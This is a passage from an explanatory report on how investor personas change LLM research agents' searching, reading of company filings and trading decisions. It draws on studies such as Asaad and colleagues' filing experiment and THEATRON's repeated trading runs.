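Removing the perspectives cut the number of sources by almost half. The number of questions stayed the same, so the full system can't have found more sources just by asking more questions. This is strong evidence that a described point of view can widen a search. Removing the follow-up questions cut the number of sources by 60%, so reading an answer before asking the next question mattered even more.

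Removing perspectives changed the outlines much less, lowering the similarity of the headings by only 0.3 percentage points. The additional sources may have supplied details that don't appear in headings, or they may have repeated what the others contained. Investment personas could likewise open different documents and still write much the same memo.

With more sources, STORM also sometimes connected facts in ways the sources did not support. Ten experienced Wikipedia editors compared its articles with those of a simpler system and preferred STORM's in 26 of 40 judgements. When they preferred the other article, they often rated STORM's as less verifiable because of these unsupported connections. An investment agent that reads more widely could make the same mistake.

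STORM's result may not carry over fully to investment styles. STORM chooses perspectives to fit each topic, whereas a value investor applies the same method to every company. GPT-3.5, an old model, wrote the questions, and a newer model might ask more varied questions without any perspective. Shao and colleagues also never removed both parts at once, or measured separately how perspectives affected the first question and the follow-ups, so the experiment can't show whether two personas that read the same answer would ask different questions next.

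A successor system, Co-STORM, gave a less encouraging result. It combines several simulated experts, who have different perspectives, with a moderator who asks about retrieved information that nobody has used yet. In *Into the Unknown Unknowns* (2024), the full system cited an average of 6.04 different web pages per answer, compared with 5.91 with one expert and the moderator, and 5.67 with several experts but no moderator. These counts are per answer, so they would not show whether two experts kept citing the same pages. But a measure of the variety of all the information collected ranked the three versions in the same order, with scores of 0.602, 0.589 and 0.577. The differences are small, and they suggest that a good follow-up question can add as much variety as several more experts.

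Planning can produce variety in finance too. *AlphaDiverse* (2026) describes agents that search for formulas to predict share returns, with a planning step that gives them complementary research directions. The full system covered 24 to 28 different mechanisms in each of four markets, compared with 7 to 10 without the planning step. A developer who mainly wants broad research on Ostrey could have one agent list what the others have not examined, and might not need personas. This approach might find the distributor's unpaid bill, though it would not reproduce how a value investor thinks.

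Agents can change their follow-up questions in response to another party's persona. *PersonaScienceBench* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 scientific tasks and a simulated researcher to consult. The researcher had one of four personas or none, and the agent could learn about the persona only through conversation. GPT-6 Astra responded differently to different researchers, and in some cases it asked targeted follow-up questions or revised its procedure. Its average score hardly changed, at 44.9 out of 100 without a persona and 46.2 across the four personas, so the final score alone would not have shown these differences in how it worked. Investment agents that reach the same verdict could also differ in how they worked, which is a good reason to record every query and document.

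## Whether personas read the same evidence differently

Agents can open the same documents and disagree about what they mean. The most direct evidence on whether an investment persona changes how a model interprets a text comes from an experiment by Asaad and colleagues, who gave every persona identical passages from company filings.

### Two scores and three conditions

The study covers 3,575 annual and quarterly reports from 2013 to 2024, all from companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. Twelve open-weight models read passages from each report, once as a neutral analyst and once under each of nine personas:

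- short seller
- risk manager
- long-only investor, who buys shares but never sells short
- value investor
- momentum trader
- credit analyst, who judges whether a company can repay its debts
- ESG investor, who considers environmental, social and governance issues
- ordinary retail investor
- sell-side analyst, who writes research for a broker's clients

Each persona was only one or two sentences long. The short seller's persona included the instruction to "Probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk", and the long-only investor's called for "upside drivers and durable strengths".

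For every filing, the model returned two scores from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The evidence score was meant to reflect what a neutral analyst would conclude from the passages alone, and the system prompt told the model not to let any persona or user affect it. The personalised score could change with the persona.

Asaad and colleagues compared three conditions:

| Condition | Passages the model reads | Where the investor's outlook appears |
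|---|---|---|
| Persona retrieval | Chosen with a query that reflects the persona | In the model's role |
| Neutral retrieval | Chosen once per filing with a neutral query, identical for every persona | In the model's role |
| User profile | The same as in neutral retrieval | In a description of the user, while the model acts as a neutral analyst |

In the third condition, for example, a user profile replaces the short-seller persona. It describes the user as "tail-risk-focused", meaning worried about rare but severe losses, and as paying close attention to debts and bad news. Five of the nine personas had a matching profile.

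The researchers estimated each persona's effect with a regression:

*score = baseline for this filing + effect of this persona + error*

Each filing has its own baseline, so having many strong companies in the sample can't make a persona look optimistic. Because every persona scored every filing, a persona's estimated effect is the average difference between its score and the neutral analyst's score on the same filing.

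### The short seller's effect, step by step

When DeepSeek-V3.1 played the short seller and read its own choice of passages, its evidence scores were 0.23 lower on average than the neutral analyst's. With identical passages, the effect was 0.195. When the same outlook appeared only in the user's profile, the effect was 0.045. Asaad and colleagues turn these figures into two percentages, ignoring plus and minus signs:

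*Retention = effect with neutral retrieval / effect with persona retrieval = 0.195 / 0.23 ≈ 85%*

*Shrinkage = 1 − (effect with user profile / effect with neutral retrieval) = 1 − 0.045 / 0.195 ≈ 77%*

Retention is the share of the effect that remains when every persona reads the same passages. Shrinkage is the share of that remaining effect that disappears when the outlook describes the user instead of the model. Of the original 0.23, choosing different passages therefore accounts for about 0.035, playing the role accounts for 0.15, and 0.045 remains after both changes. Asaad and colleagues acknowledge that this arithmetic does not prove that the causes are separate.

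A third measure, leakage, shows how well the model kept the user's outlook out of the evidence score:

*Leakage = profile's effect on the evidence score / (its effect on the evidence score + its effect on the personalised score)*

If the downside-focused profile lowered the personalised score by 0.255, leakage would be 0.045 / (0.255 + 0.045), or 15%. It would be zero if only the personalised score changed, and 50% if both scores changed equally.

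### How much of the effect survives identical evidence

Across the twelve models, personas moved the evidence score by an average of 0.20, ranging from 0.02 for Gemma 4 31B to 0.40 for Llama 3.1 8B. On average, 69% of the effect remained when the evidence was identical, with a range of 44% to 89%. For the short-seller persona alone, the median across models was 89%.

These averages cover only four personas: the short seller, the risk manager, the long-only investor and the ESG investor. Asaad and colleagues chose them because they had the strongest effects among those with a matching profile. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the average effect is 0.20 for these four and 0.11 for all nine personas. The next table gives each persona's effect on the evidence score.

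| Persona | DeepSeek-V3.1, persona retrieval | DeepSeek-V3.1, identical passages | Range across 12 models, identical passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk manager | −0.30 | −0.27 | −0.57 to +0.12 |
| Short seller | −0.23 | −0.20 | −0.72 to +0.01 |
| Long-only investor | +0.20 | +0.14 | −0.03 to +0.17 |
| Sell-side analyst | +0.09 | +0.07 | −0.33 to +0.07 |
| ESG investor | −0.07 | −0.04 | −0.15 to +0.03 |
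| Momentum trader | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.14 to +0.03 |
| Value investor | −0.04 | −0.06 | −0.28 to +0.06 |
| Credit analyst | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.14 to +0.17 |
| Retail investor | 0.00 | +0.01 | −0.09 to +0.06 |

The largest effects come mostly from personas described as looking for good or bad news. The momentum trader had almost no average effect, and the value investor's effect was within 0.10 of zero in eleven of the twelve models. Both styles depend heavily on the share price, which the prompt did not include. A value investor can't calculate a margin of safety (the gap between what a company is worth and what it costs) without a price, and the momentum persona had to look for trends in the business instead of the shares. The experiment is therefore a weak test of two of the best-known investment styles.

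The share of the effect that comes from retrieval would probably be larger in a real research agent. The personas' queries returned much the same passages, with a median overlap of 0.66 between personas, or about six shared passages if each persona retrieves eight. The short seller's queries drew more on the section about risks, which supplied 20.9% of its passages, compared with 13.9% for the neutral analyst. But all the passages came from a single filing, while an agent that searches news, transcripts and competitors' accounts has many more opportunities to find different evidence.

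*Why Don't We Agree?* (Cookson and Niessner, 2020) offers a rough comparison with human investors. It studied users of an investor social network who followed different investment approaches, such as technical or fundamental analysis. Their disagreements came about equally from having different information and from interpreting information differently. People choose from far more information than eight passages, so this comparison doesn't show that models interpret more and search less than people do.

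The size of the effect also depends on how much room the evidence leaves for judgement. Asaad and colleagues ran a smaller version of the test on DeepSeek-V3.1 with other kinds of documents and personas suited to them, such as a "fiscal hawk" for government reports. With identical evidence, the median effect was 0.14 for company filings and 0.114 for medical trials, but only 0.024 for government reports and 0.012 for court opinions. The last two tasks were to decide whether a report supported its own summary and whether an opinion supported its own ruling, which leaves little room for disagreement.

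### What changes in the explanations

The personas changed the model's written reasons as well as its scores. Asaad and colleagues used embeddings to measure how similar each persona's explanation was to the neutral analyst's explanation of the same filing, with a value of 1 for identical meaning. On DeepSeek-V3.1, the median similarity was 0.721 with persona retrieval, 0.805 with identical passages and 0.849 with user profiles. Fixing the passages therefore brought the explanations closer together than then moving the outlook into a profile did, but moving the outlook had the larger effect on the scores. The passages seem to have had more influence on what the model discussed, and the role more influence on how it scored the filing.

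The similarity scores mix topic, opinion and tone, so they don't measure how much of the difference was only in tone. The last figure covers five profiles, while the other two cover nine personas.

When the short seller read a report from the chipmaker AMD for the first quarter of 2021, much of its pessimism came from the passages it had retrieved. It emphasised restrictive debt terms and a possible write-down after AMD's merger with Xilinx. Given the neutral passages instead, it emphasised that revenue had risen 93% to $3.4 billion, and its evidence score changed by 0.50.

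A Coca-Cola report from October 2023 is a clearer example of two personas reading the same evidence differently. The passages described $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, and a tax dispute that could cost $5.6 billion for 2007 to 2009 alone. Given the same passages, the long-only investor gave an evidence score of +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short seller gave −0.30 and recommended selling. The neutral analyst recommended holding.

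The long-only investor considered Coca-Cola's tax dispute manageable, given the company's finances. The short seller called the tax risks "major red flags" and noted that Coca-Cola was taking 120 days to pay its suppliers, which can make a company's cash position look better than it is. The long-only investor's explanation didn't mention this, and it is the sort of detail a short seller should notice.

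Asaad and colleagues chose this filing because it had the largest gap between the two personas under persona retrieval, so it isn't typical. The gap was 1.20 with persona retrieval and 0.50 with identical passages, which suggests that interpretation accounts for only 42% of the disagreement, although they write that it explains most of it. The 0.50 gap was still enough to change "buy" to "sell".

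### The model's role and the user's profile

When the outlook was given in a user profile instead of a role, the recommendation for Coca-Cola was "hold" for both outlooks, and the evidence scores were all between +0.10 and +0.20. This pattern was common. For the short seller, moving the outlook to the user's profile removed 51% to 87% of the effect that had remained when the evidence was identical (median 73%). Leakage averaged 19% and ranged from 5% to 37% by model.

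In a check that varied the format, the profile's effect was 16% to 39% of the role's effect in either format, so the two-score format doesn't seem to be the main reason for the reduction. Some of it may come from the wording, because the role includes an instruction to probe for hidden liabilities, while the profile only describes a user's preferences.

A profile can also make a model agree with a user when it shouldn't. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tested which kinds of personal context have this effect. The effect was largest when a one-paragraph profile matched the user and came directly before the question, and it weakened when 32,000 tokens of other text separated the profile from the question. In *Greener Than Humans?*, Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) asked models about the environment after prompts such as "You are a CFO" and "I am a CFO". Assigned roles affected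 the answers, and the models also shifted towards the views that users said they held.

In Asaad and colleagues' study, the effect that remained after both changes was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. They suggest that the models rely more on the user's outlook when a company is less familiar or its report less standardised. A developer who wants several agents to read a filing differently should probably put the investment style in the role. Putting it in the profile is better for getting one reading of the evidence with advice that suits a particular investor, although that reading won't be completely neutral.

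### Failure or intended behaviour

Asaad and colleagues treat the movement in the evidence score as a failure because they had told the models to keep that score neutral. In a real product, two users could receive different "neutral" readings of the same filing without knowing it. People who build persona agents, however, want this movement. Zhu and colleagues intend every FundaPod agent to represent a distinct investment philosophy, "not just a generic role label", and an agent whose philosophy never affected its reading of a filing would not serve that purpose.

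The two groups disagree less than this suggests. Asaad and colleagues accept that a persona may affect a personalised recommendation and object only when it changes a score that is meant to be neutral. Both groups also assume that a persona can change more than the wording, and the experiment supports this.

It may understate a persona's effect in an ordinary investment agent, which isn't told to keep the persona out of its judgement. In the Coca-Cola example with identical passages, the two evidence scores differed by 0.50 and the two personalised scores by 1.00.

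But a builder who wants a different philosophy needs more than a model that is gloomier about every company.

### Level shift and reordering

Suppose a model scores four companies with no persona, then as a short seller and as a value investor:

| Company | Neutral | Short seller | Value investor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.0 | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| D | −0.3 | −0.6 | 0.1 |
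| **Average** | **0.15** | **−0.15** | **0.15** |

The short seller scores every company 0.3 lower than the neutral analyst does and keeps them in the same order. This is a level shift, which a developer could reproduce by subtracting 0.3 from the neutral scores. The value investor's scores have the same average as the neutral analyst's but favor different companies, which is reordering. This could happen if Company A is an excellent business at a very high price and Company D is a dull one that is cheap.

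Every change in a score has two parts:

*persona's score − neutral score = average shift + change specific to this company*

The short seller has an average shift of −0.3 and no company-specific changes. The value investor's average shift is zero, but its company-specific changes are −0.8, +0.1, +0.3 and +0.4. A regression like the one Asaad and colleagues used reports only the average shift and leaves the rest in the error term, so it would estimate an effect of zero for this value investor.

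Rank correlation detects what the average misses. It is 1 when two rankings are the same and −1 when one is the reverse of the other:

*rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (n × (n² − 1))*

Here *n* is the number of companies. Company A falls three places, from first to fourth, and the other three companies each move up one. The squared differences are 9, 1, 1 and 1, which add up to 12, so the correlation is 1 − 72/60 = −0.2. The short seller's correlation with the neutral analyst is 1.

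Conversely, a rank correlation can miss differences in how high or low the scores are overall. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared models that graded essays and found that some were much harsher than others, with strictness spanning 219 points. Yet the models' correlations with the reference grades were similar, between 0.47 and 0.56.

A level shift can still change decisions. If the agent buys every company that scores above 0.2, the neutral analyst buys A and B, the short seller buys only A, and the value investor buys B and C. The short seller rejects B only because its lower scoring moves B from just above the threshold to below it. If the agent instead buys the two highest-ranked companies, the neutral analyst and the short seller both choose A and B, while the value investor still chooses B and C.

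### What the return figures say about rankings

Asaad and colleagues conclude that personas mainly raise or lower the scores and leave the ranking of companies largely unchanged. They base this on later share returns. For each persona, they sorted about 3,400 filings by evidence score into five equal groups, then compared the returns of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring groups over the next year, relative to the S&P 500. The table gives the difference in percentage points for six of the nine personas.

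| Persona | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Average of 12 models |
|---|---|---|
| Value investor | +4.75 | +5.63 |
| Long-only investor | +3.68 | +3.84 |
| Credit analyst | +5.30 | +3.29 |
| Short seller | +1.04 | +2.72 |
| Momentum trader | +3.60 | +1.70 |
| Risk manager | −1.40 | +0.08 |

Averaged across the twelve models, eight of the nine personas had a clearly positive difference. This suggests their scores contain some information about future returns, but it doesn't show the personas rank companies alike. Suppose companies A to D later return 5%, 9%, 2% and 0%. The neutral analyst's top two, A and B, beat its bottom two by an average of 6 points, and the value investor's top two, B and C, beat its bottom two by an average of 3. Both rankings look useful, although the correlation between them is −0.2.

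The differences between the rows are a reason to suspect reordering. If every persona only shifted all the scores up or down, they would all sort the filings into the same five groups and have the same return difference. Instead, the return differences range from about zero to more than five points. Some of this variation could be chance, because the models used only a limited set of scores and the researchers broke the many ties at random. The researchers give no margins of error for these figures.

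The risk manager is the persona most likely to have actually ranked the companies differently. Its scores had almost no relationship with returns, but they had the strongest relationship of any persona's with how much the share price fluctuated over the following month. This is what one would expect if it ranked companies by risk rather than potential gain.

The value investor's average effect was close to zero in most models, yet its ranking had the best returns. It may have reordered the companies, as in the four-company example, or simply ranked them as the neutral analyst did. The published figures are not enough to tell which, because they include neither the neutral analyst's returns nor any persona's rank correlation with the neutral analyst. The short seller's average effect is well established, but how much it reorders companies is just as uncertain.

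The personas' effects varied by company. On DeepSeek-V3.1 with persona retrieval, the gap between the highest and lowest of the nine personas' scores averaged 0.66 for property companies and 0.52 for utilities. For one report by Cooper Companies, a medical device maker, the scores ran from −0.60 to +0.85. However, uneven shifts don't always change the order of the scores, and some of the unevenness arose because the personas read different passages.

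### Stricter judges and changing disagreement

In an experiment outside finance, Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues (2026) had six models adopt personas and judge how relevant documents were to search queries (*Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation*). Every persona read the same summaries of about 80 tokens each. The personas included subject experts, an evidence checker, and people whose background was unrelated to the query. The researchers then used the judgements to rank the search systems that had found the documents.

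With most of the larger models, the personas mainly made the judge stricter or more lenient. The search systems' scores rose or fell together, and their ranking stayed close to the one based on human judgements. The larger models mostly scored around 0.9 on Kendall's tau, another measure of rank agreement, both with and without a persona. The smallest models were less stable. On one dataset, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.90 without a persona and between 0.63 and 0.85 with one. Its personas reordered the systems but moved them away from the human ranking, so reordering alone is not a sign of expertise.

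Even with the larger models, the order of the top few systems varied more than the order of the whole list. This would matter to an investor who buys only an agent's favourite shares. The stable overall rankings may also hide changes in individual judgements, because each system's score is an average over dozens of queries.

Differences between financial personas can depend on what they read. In *Interpreting the Interpreter*, Collodel (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Flash simulate 30 traders who differed in risk attitude, biases and style of analysis, and forecast interest rates from transcripts of 293 European Central Bank press conferences. The traders' forecasts were more spread out after some conferences than others. The spread would have stayed about the same if each type of trader had always forecast higher or lower by a fixed amount. It had a correlation of up to 0.53 with how much actual market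 rates moved the next day.

The traders' disagreement may nevertheless owe little to their personas, because 30 neutral forecasts might also have varied more after an ambiguous statement. Comparing the traders' forecasts with neutral ones would show how much the personas added. The result did hold when Collodel created the traders before giving the model the transcript, which rules out the possibility that the model generated more varied traders for more confusing conferences.

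### How a change of mood can look like analysis

A general leaning towards buying or selling can change much more than a score. Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, found a single neuron in each of five open models that controlled this leaning. They could make a model more inclined to buy or sell by raising or lowering the neuron's value, without changing the prompt. They gave the models no investor persona, checklist or style.

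They then built a simple research agent on one of the models, Qwen3-8B, and had it study the latest earnings calls of 417 companies. For each company, the agent wrote four search queries, chose four passages to open, made a decision and wrote a short memo. By default it strongly favored buying. When they moved it to a neutral position, the emphasis on bad news rose by 88% in the queries, 41% in the passages it opened and 74% in the memos.

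Changing one number gave the two sets of memos such different questions, evidence and reasons that a reader might think two investors had written them. The short seller's remarks about Coca-Cola's tax dispute and supplier payments could also have a simple cause, such as pessimism. A developer could test this by comparing the short seller with an analyst told only to be pessimistic. If both notice the 120-day payment terms, the short-seller persona has probably added little beyond pessimism.

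A change in the model's overall optimism can even look like a change in how it ranks stocks. In another test, the same model scored 427 stocks each week. At its default setting, so many stocks received the maximum score that chance largely determined which ones entered a 100-stock portfolio. Making the model less optimistic separated the tied stocks and changed the portfolio. A persona that lowers every score could have the same effect, so a developer who wants to compare rankings needs a scale on which few companies reach the top or bottom.

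The length of the text also matters. Park and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to be pessimistic and added unrelated earnings calls before the relevant evidence. As the text grew from about 550 to 16,000 tokens, the instruction had less effect, but the adjusted neuron kept the model equally pessimistic. Asaad and colleagues' personas read only about 3,200 tokens per filing, so the same short-seller prompt might have a weaker effect on an agent that reads a whole annual report.

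## Whether personas make different decisions and keep to them

A persona may make an agent read a filing more pessimistically without changing its trades. The persona matters to an investor only if it changes the agent's decisions, and does so in much the same way on every run. In *THEATRON*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions by giving three personas the same market data for 102 trading days and running each persona five times.

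### Three biases and two stocks

The personas are short descriptions of biases that behavioural economists study:

- **Overconfidence:** the trader trusts its own signals, underestimates risk and trades too much.
- **Loss aversion:** the trader feels losses more strongly than gains, protects its capital and takes profits early.
- **Herding:** the trader buys when prices or sentiment are rising and sells when they are falling.

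None of these is an investment style, since none specifies how the agent should judge a company. Herding comes closest because it resembles momentum investing.

On each trading day from 2 January to 30 May 2025, the model received the price of Apple or Tesla shares, news summaries, passages from company filings and the result of its previous decision. It answered "buy", "hold" or "sell" with a short reason. Each decision applied only until the next trading day. "Buy" made money if the price rose in that time, "sell" made money if it fell, and "hold" meant having no position.

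Wang and colleagues used four models and presented each persona in three ways: as a description alone, with one worked example, and with an instruction to reason step by step. They tested three personas on two stocks and ran each combination five times, for a total of 360 runs. Another 40 runs without a persona served as the neutral baseline. The researchers scored only the decisions and returns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the personas gave different reasons.

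### The between/within ratio

The between/within ratio compares the difference between personas with the chance variation between repeat runs:

*ratio = average difference between runs of different personas / average difference between repeat runs of one persona*

A ratio of 1 means that changing the persona makes no more difference than running the same one again. For actions, the difference between two runs is the share of days on which their decisions differed. For returns, it is the average gap between their running totals of gains and losses.

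Suppose a value persona and a short-seller persona each trade Ostrey Pumps, the invented company, twice over five days:

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Day 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price change after the decision | +1% | 0% | −2% | +3% | 0% |
| Value, run 1 | Buy | Buy | Hold | Buy | Hold |
| Value, run 2 | Buy | Buy | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| Short seller, run 1 | Sell | Hold | Sell | Sell | Hold |
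| Short seller, run 2 | Sell | Hold | Sell | Hold | Hold |

The two value runs differ on one day in five, or 0.2, and so do the two short-seller runs. The four pairs of one value run and one short-seller run differ on 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6 of the days, an average of 0.75. The ratio for actions is 0.75 / 0.2, or 3.75.

For returns, the running totals of the two value runs are 1, 1, 1, 4, 4 and 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, which differ by 1.2 percentage points on average. The two short-seller runs also differ by 1.2 points on average. The average gap between the personas is 2.0 points, so the ratio of the gap between personas to the gap between repeat runs is 2.0 / 1.2, or about 1.7. This is lower than the ratio for actions because the repeat runs happened to differ on the day with the largest price move, and that difference stays in the running total afterwards.

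### How far the personas moved the models

Wang and colleagues used permutation tests, which shuffle the labels on the runs, to check whether chance could explain the differences. If the persona has no effect, shuffled labels should produce differences about as large as the true labels do. Each comparison with the baseline had five runs with the persona and five without, and the researchers calculated the difference for all 252 ways to split the ten runs into two groups of five. Swapping the two groups gives the same result, so the lowest possible p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008.

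When the model received only the persona's description, all 24 comparisons of actions reached that minimum, and 21 of the 24 comparisons of returns were significant after a correction for the number of tests. The personas clearly changed the models' decisions, though not always by much. Loss aversion changed GPT-5.4-mini's decisions about Apple on only about 8 percentage points more days than chance variation did. For overconfidence on Qwen3 8B, the figure was 98 points.

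Two of the personas also changed the models' decisions in the expected direction. With no persona, GPT-5.4-mini chose "hold" on 90% of days for Apple and 75% for Tesla. Across the four models, the overconfidence persona raised the share of days with a buy or sell decision by 22.5 to 96.5 percentage points. The herding persona raised the share of days on which the agent followed the latest price move by 32 to 67 percentage points. The herding description practically states that rule, so this result partly tests whether models follow instructions.

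Loss aversion showed no significant effect in the expected direction. Wang and colleagues expected loss-averse agents to choose "hold" more often after a loss than after a gain, compared with the baseline. This happened in only two of the eight combinations of model and stock, and in five of the other six, every run showed the opposite. But with five runs, the lowest p-value this test can produce is 0.0625, so no effect in either direction could have been significant.

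The opposite pattern may not be a failure. The persona is described as "quick to lock in profits", and an agent could reasonably do that by leaving the market after a gain. The actions are also ambiguous because the basic prompt doesn't explain that "sell" is a bet against the shares. In a later test on the drug company BioMarin, the loss-averse Qwen3 14B chose "sell" on 76% of days, possibly to stay out of the market.

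The main result also held in further tests on BioMarin, and on Apple shares from June to October 2025, where every comparison with the baseline was significant for both actions and returns. Apple's price fell 17.4% in the original period and rose 30.5% in the later one, so the effect doesn't depend on a falling share price.

Wang and colleagues also reworded each description in two ways without changing its meaning. Changing the persona made more difference than changing the wording in 15 of 16 comparisons, with the exception of Qwen3 8B's returns on Apple. Wording still mattered a good deal to that model's decisions on Apple, which differed on 9% of days between repeat runs, 32% between wordings of the same persona and 58% between personas. Someone who tested only one wording of each persona could mistake some of the effect of the wording for a difference in outlook.

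### Action collapse

A high ratio doesn't show that an agent is using the evidence. If one persona always buys and another always sells, their decisions differ every day and their repeat runs never differ, so the ratio is as high as it can get. Wang and colleagues call this action collapse. They look for it with action entropy, which measures how varied an agent's decisions are:

*entropy = −(b × ln b + h × ln h + s × ln s)*

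Here *b*, *h* and *s* are the shares of days on which the agent buys, holds and sells, and a share of zero adds nothing to the entropy. An agent that always buys has an entropy of 0. One that buys on half the days and holds on the rest has an entropy of 0.69, and an even split among all three actions gives the maximum of 1.10. The table shows the results for personas given only as a description.

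| Model | Ratio for actions (Apple, Tesla) | Ratio for returns (Apple, Tesla) | Entropy: overconfidence | Entropy: loss aversion | Entropy: herding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.9, 2.4 | 1.2, 1.8 | 1.03 | 0.59 | 1.03 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.6, 4.2 | 4.1, 3.1 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 8B | 14.2, 12.5 | 2.6, 12.9 | 0.26 | 0.45 | 0.77 |
| Qwen3 14B | 5.7, 12.2 | 4.4, 5.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.83 |

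Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the overconfident persona, bought Tesla on all 102 days in all five runs, regardless of price moves or news. Wang and colleagues report a logarithmic return of −9.05% in every run, which corresponds to the 8.65% fall in Tesla's share price. The persona was described as trading too much, but it got the same result as a passive investor who bought once and kept the shares.

Across 20 combinations of model, stock and presentation that Wang and colleagues chose in advance, lower entropy was associated with a higher ratio for returns (a correlation of −0.72). Some of the strongest apparent separation between personas therefore came from agents whose decisions varied little.

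Identical repeat runs do not always indicate collapse. In the later Apple test, Gemini's herding persona made the same decisions in all five runs, but it switched between buying and selling and followed the latest price move 95% of the time. Its description specified what to do when prices rose or fell, whereas the overconfidence description mostly described an attitude. This suggests that an investment persona needs explicit conditions for buying and selling, like the four grounds for a sale in the public Buffett pack. However, a two-line program could follow the herding rule just as well.

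### Unstable switching

GPT-5.4-mini's overconfident persona, by contrast, used all three actions, but its results varied widely between runs. Five runs on Apple with identical prompts and market data ended with returns from −27.3% to +11.7%, so a single run would have been a poor guide to how an overconfident trader would have done.

The persona is probably not the only cause of the variation in returns. GPT-5.4-mini's final returns on Apple had a standard deviation of 15.4 points with the overconfident persona and 5.9 points with no persona. But with no persona it chose "hold" on nine days in ten, so it had little money at risk and its returns could hardly vary. Qwen3 14B traded more often with no persona, and its returns on Apple had a standard deviation of 15.6 points.

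Turning down a model's randomness may not make its decisions fully consistent, because commercial models can still vary a little between runs. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that one different trade early on can change the decisions that follow.

Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, measured how often models choose differently when given the same decision again. They work for the laboratory that runs two platforms for cryptocurrency trading agents, and they replayed situations that its agents had faced. When the models had to make a trade, Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction across three repeats in 35% of cases, and two Qwen3.7 models did so in about 90% to 95%. The agents could choose among many assets, so their choices could vary in far more ways than those of Wang and colleagues' agents. The choices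 were no better than chance in any of the repeats, which suggests that the models had no strong reason to prefer one trade to another.

### What examples, reasoning and training changed

Wang and colleagues then gave each persona a worked example. All three examples described the same mixed news, but the overconfident trader bought, the loss-averse one held and the herding one sold. The personas then made clearly distinct decisions for every model and stock, but Gemini's overconfident persona still bought almost every day. This lack of variation even helped raise Gemini's ratio for actions on Apple from 4.6 to 11.1.

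In another version, the news was good and all three example traders bought, but the loss-averse agents still bought on no more than about 5% of days, so they were not simply copying the examples. Changing the example still altered 20% to 27% of decisions on average, so adding one to a persona pack will probably affect the agent's decisions as well as the format of its answers.

Step-by-step reasoning had mixed effects. For GPT-5.4-mini on Apple, it raised the ratio for returns from 1.2 to 3.1 but lowered the ratio for actions from 2.9 to 2.0. It did not fix Gemini's collapse.

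Fine-tuning completed the loss-averse persona's collapse into a single action. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B on 2,202 decisions that GPT-4.1-mini had labelled for the three personas. Of the 816 labels for loss aversion, 813 were "hold" and none was "sell". With that persona, the trained model held every day, so it had learned the most common label rather than when a loss-averse trader would act.

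### Investment styles tested on different data

Few studies compare investment styles on identical data with repeat runs. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Institutional Portfolio Management* (Abe, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) was an early one. It asked GPT-4 on 593 weekdays whether a portfolio of shares and bonds would rise by more than 2%, fall by more than 2% or do neither over the next five days. The model answered five times each as a short-, medium- and long-term investor.

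The three personas were right 34.5%, 33.3% and 35.2% of the time. Random guessing would have scored 33.3%, and always answering "neither" would have scored 47%. The long-term persona mentioned growth more often in its reasons, but its long horizon was of little use for a five-day forecast. A majority vote of the three personas (36.6%) was no better than a majority vote of five runs of the long-term persona alone (37.8%).

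*Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) compared fundamental traders, who rely on company accounts, with technical traders, who rely on price patterns. The fundamental traders' prompt lists figures for debt and cash flow, while the technical traders' prompt lists prices and trends, so the data alone could explain any difference in how the two groups trade. One of the simulated markets in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* has the same problem. Its value investors receive valuation figures and may put up to 60% of their wealth into a trade, while its momentum investors receive price trends and may put in up to 70%.

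Li and colleagues mainly studied when agents would abandon their style. Every ten trading days, each of 32 agents reviewed its results and chose whether to switch. For each of four traits, half of the agents had a strong version, and the researchers repeated the simulation with four models. In all four models, loss aversion made agents stay with a losing style. The description of that trait included an instruction to postpone major switches after losses, which may be why the effect was much clearer than in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

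Explicit instructions did not always change how agents behaved. Agents told to follow the crowd did so reliably on only one model, and agents told to worry about mispriced shares did not move towards fundamental analysis on any model. In one logged review, a fundamental trader switched to technical trading because that style had earned more and 25 of the 32 agents were using it. The switch was reasonable because the prompt had told it to maximise profit, but a value persona given the same instruction might not stick to value investing for long.

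A model's own leanings can also be mistaken for an investment style. *Quant-Arena* (2026) examined the holdings of nine models that developed trading strategies. Eight leaned towards smaller companies, and seven towards shares that were cheap relative to the company's book value (its assets minus its debts), as a value persona might.

### Portfolios built from famous investors' rules

*GuruAgents* comes closer to comparing investment styles, because all five of its agents chose from the same stocks, those in the Nasdaq-100 index of large, mostly technology companies. The agents represent Warren Buffett, his teacher Benjamin Graham, the hedge fund manager Joel Greenblatt and the finance scholars Joseph Piotroski and Edward Altman. All ran on GPT-4o and rebuilt their portfolios every quarter from late 2023 to mid-2025.

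Each agent calls tools that calculate financial ratios, combines the ratios into a score for each company, and turns the scores into portfolio weights. The prompt specifies almost all of this process. In the Buffett agent's basic score, return on equity (profit relative to the owners' investment) counts for 28%, the ability to pay interest for 22%, profit margin for 18%, sales relative to assets for 12%, and price for only 10%. Two measures of short-term finances make up the rest. The prompt also sets fixed bonuses and penalties and explains how to break ties. It includes Buffett's advice to be greedy when others are fearful, but nothing in the scoring measures fear or greed.

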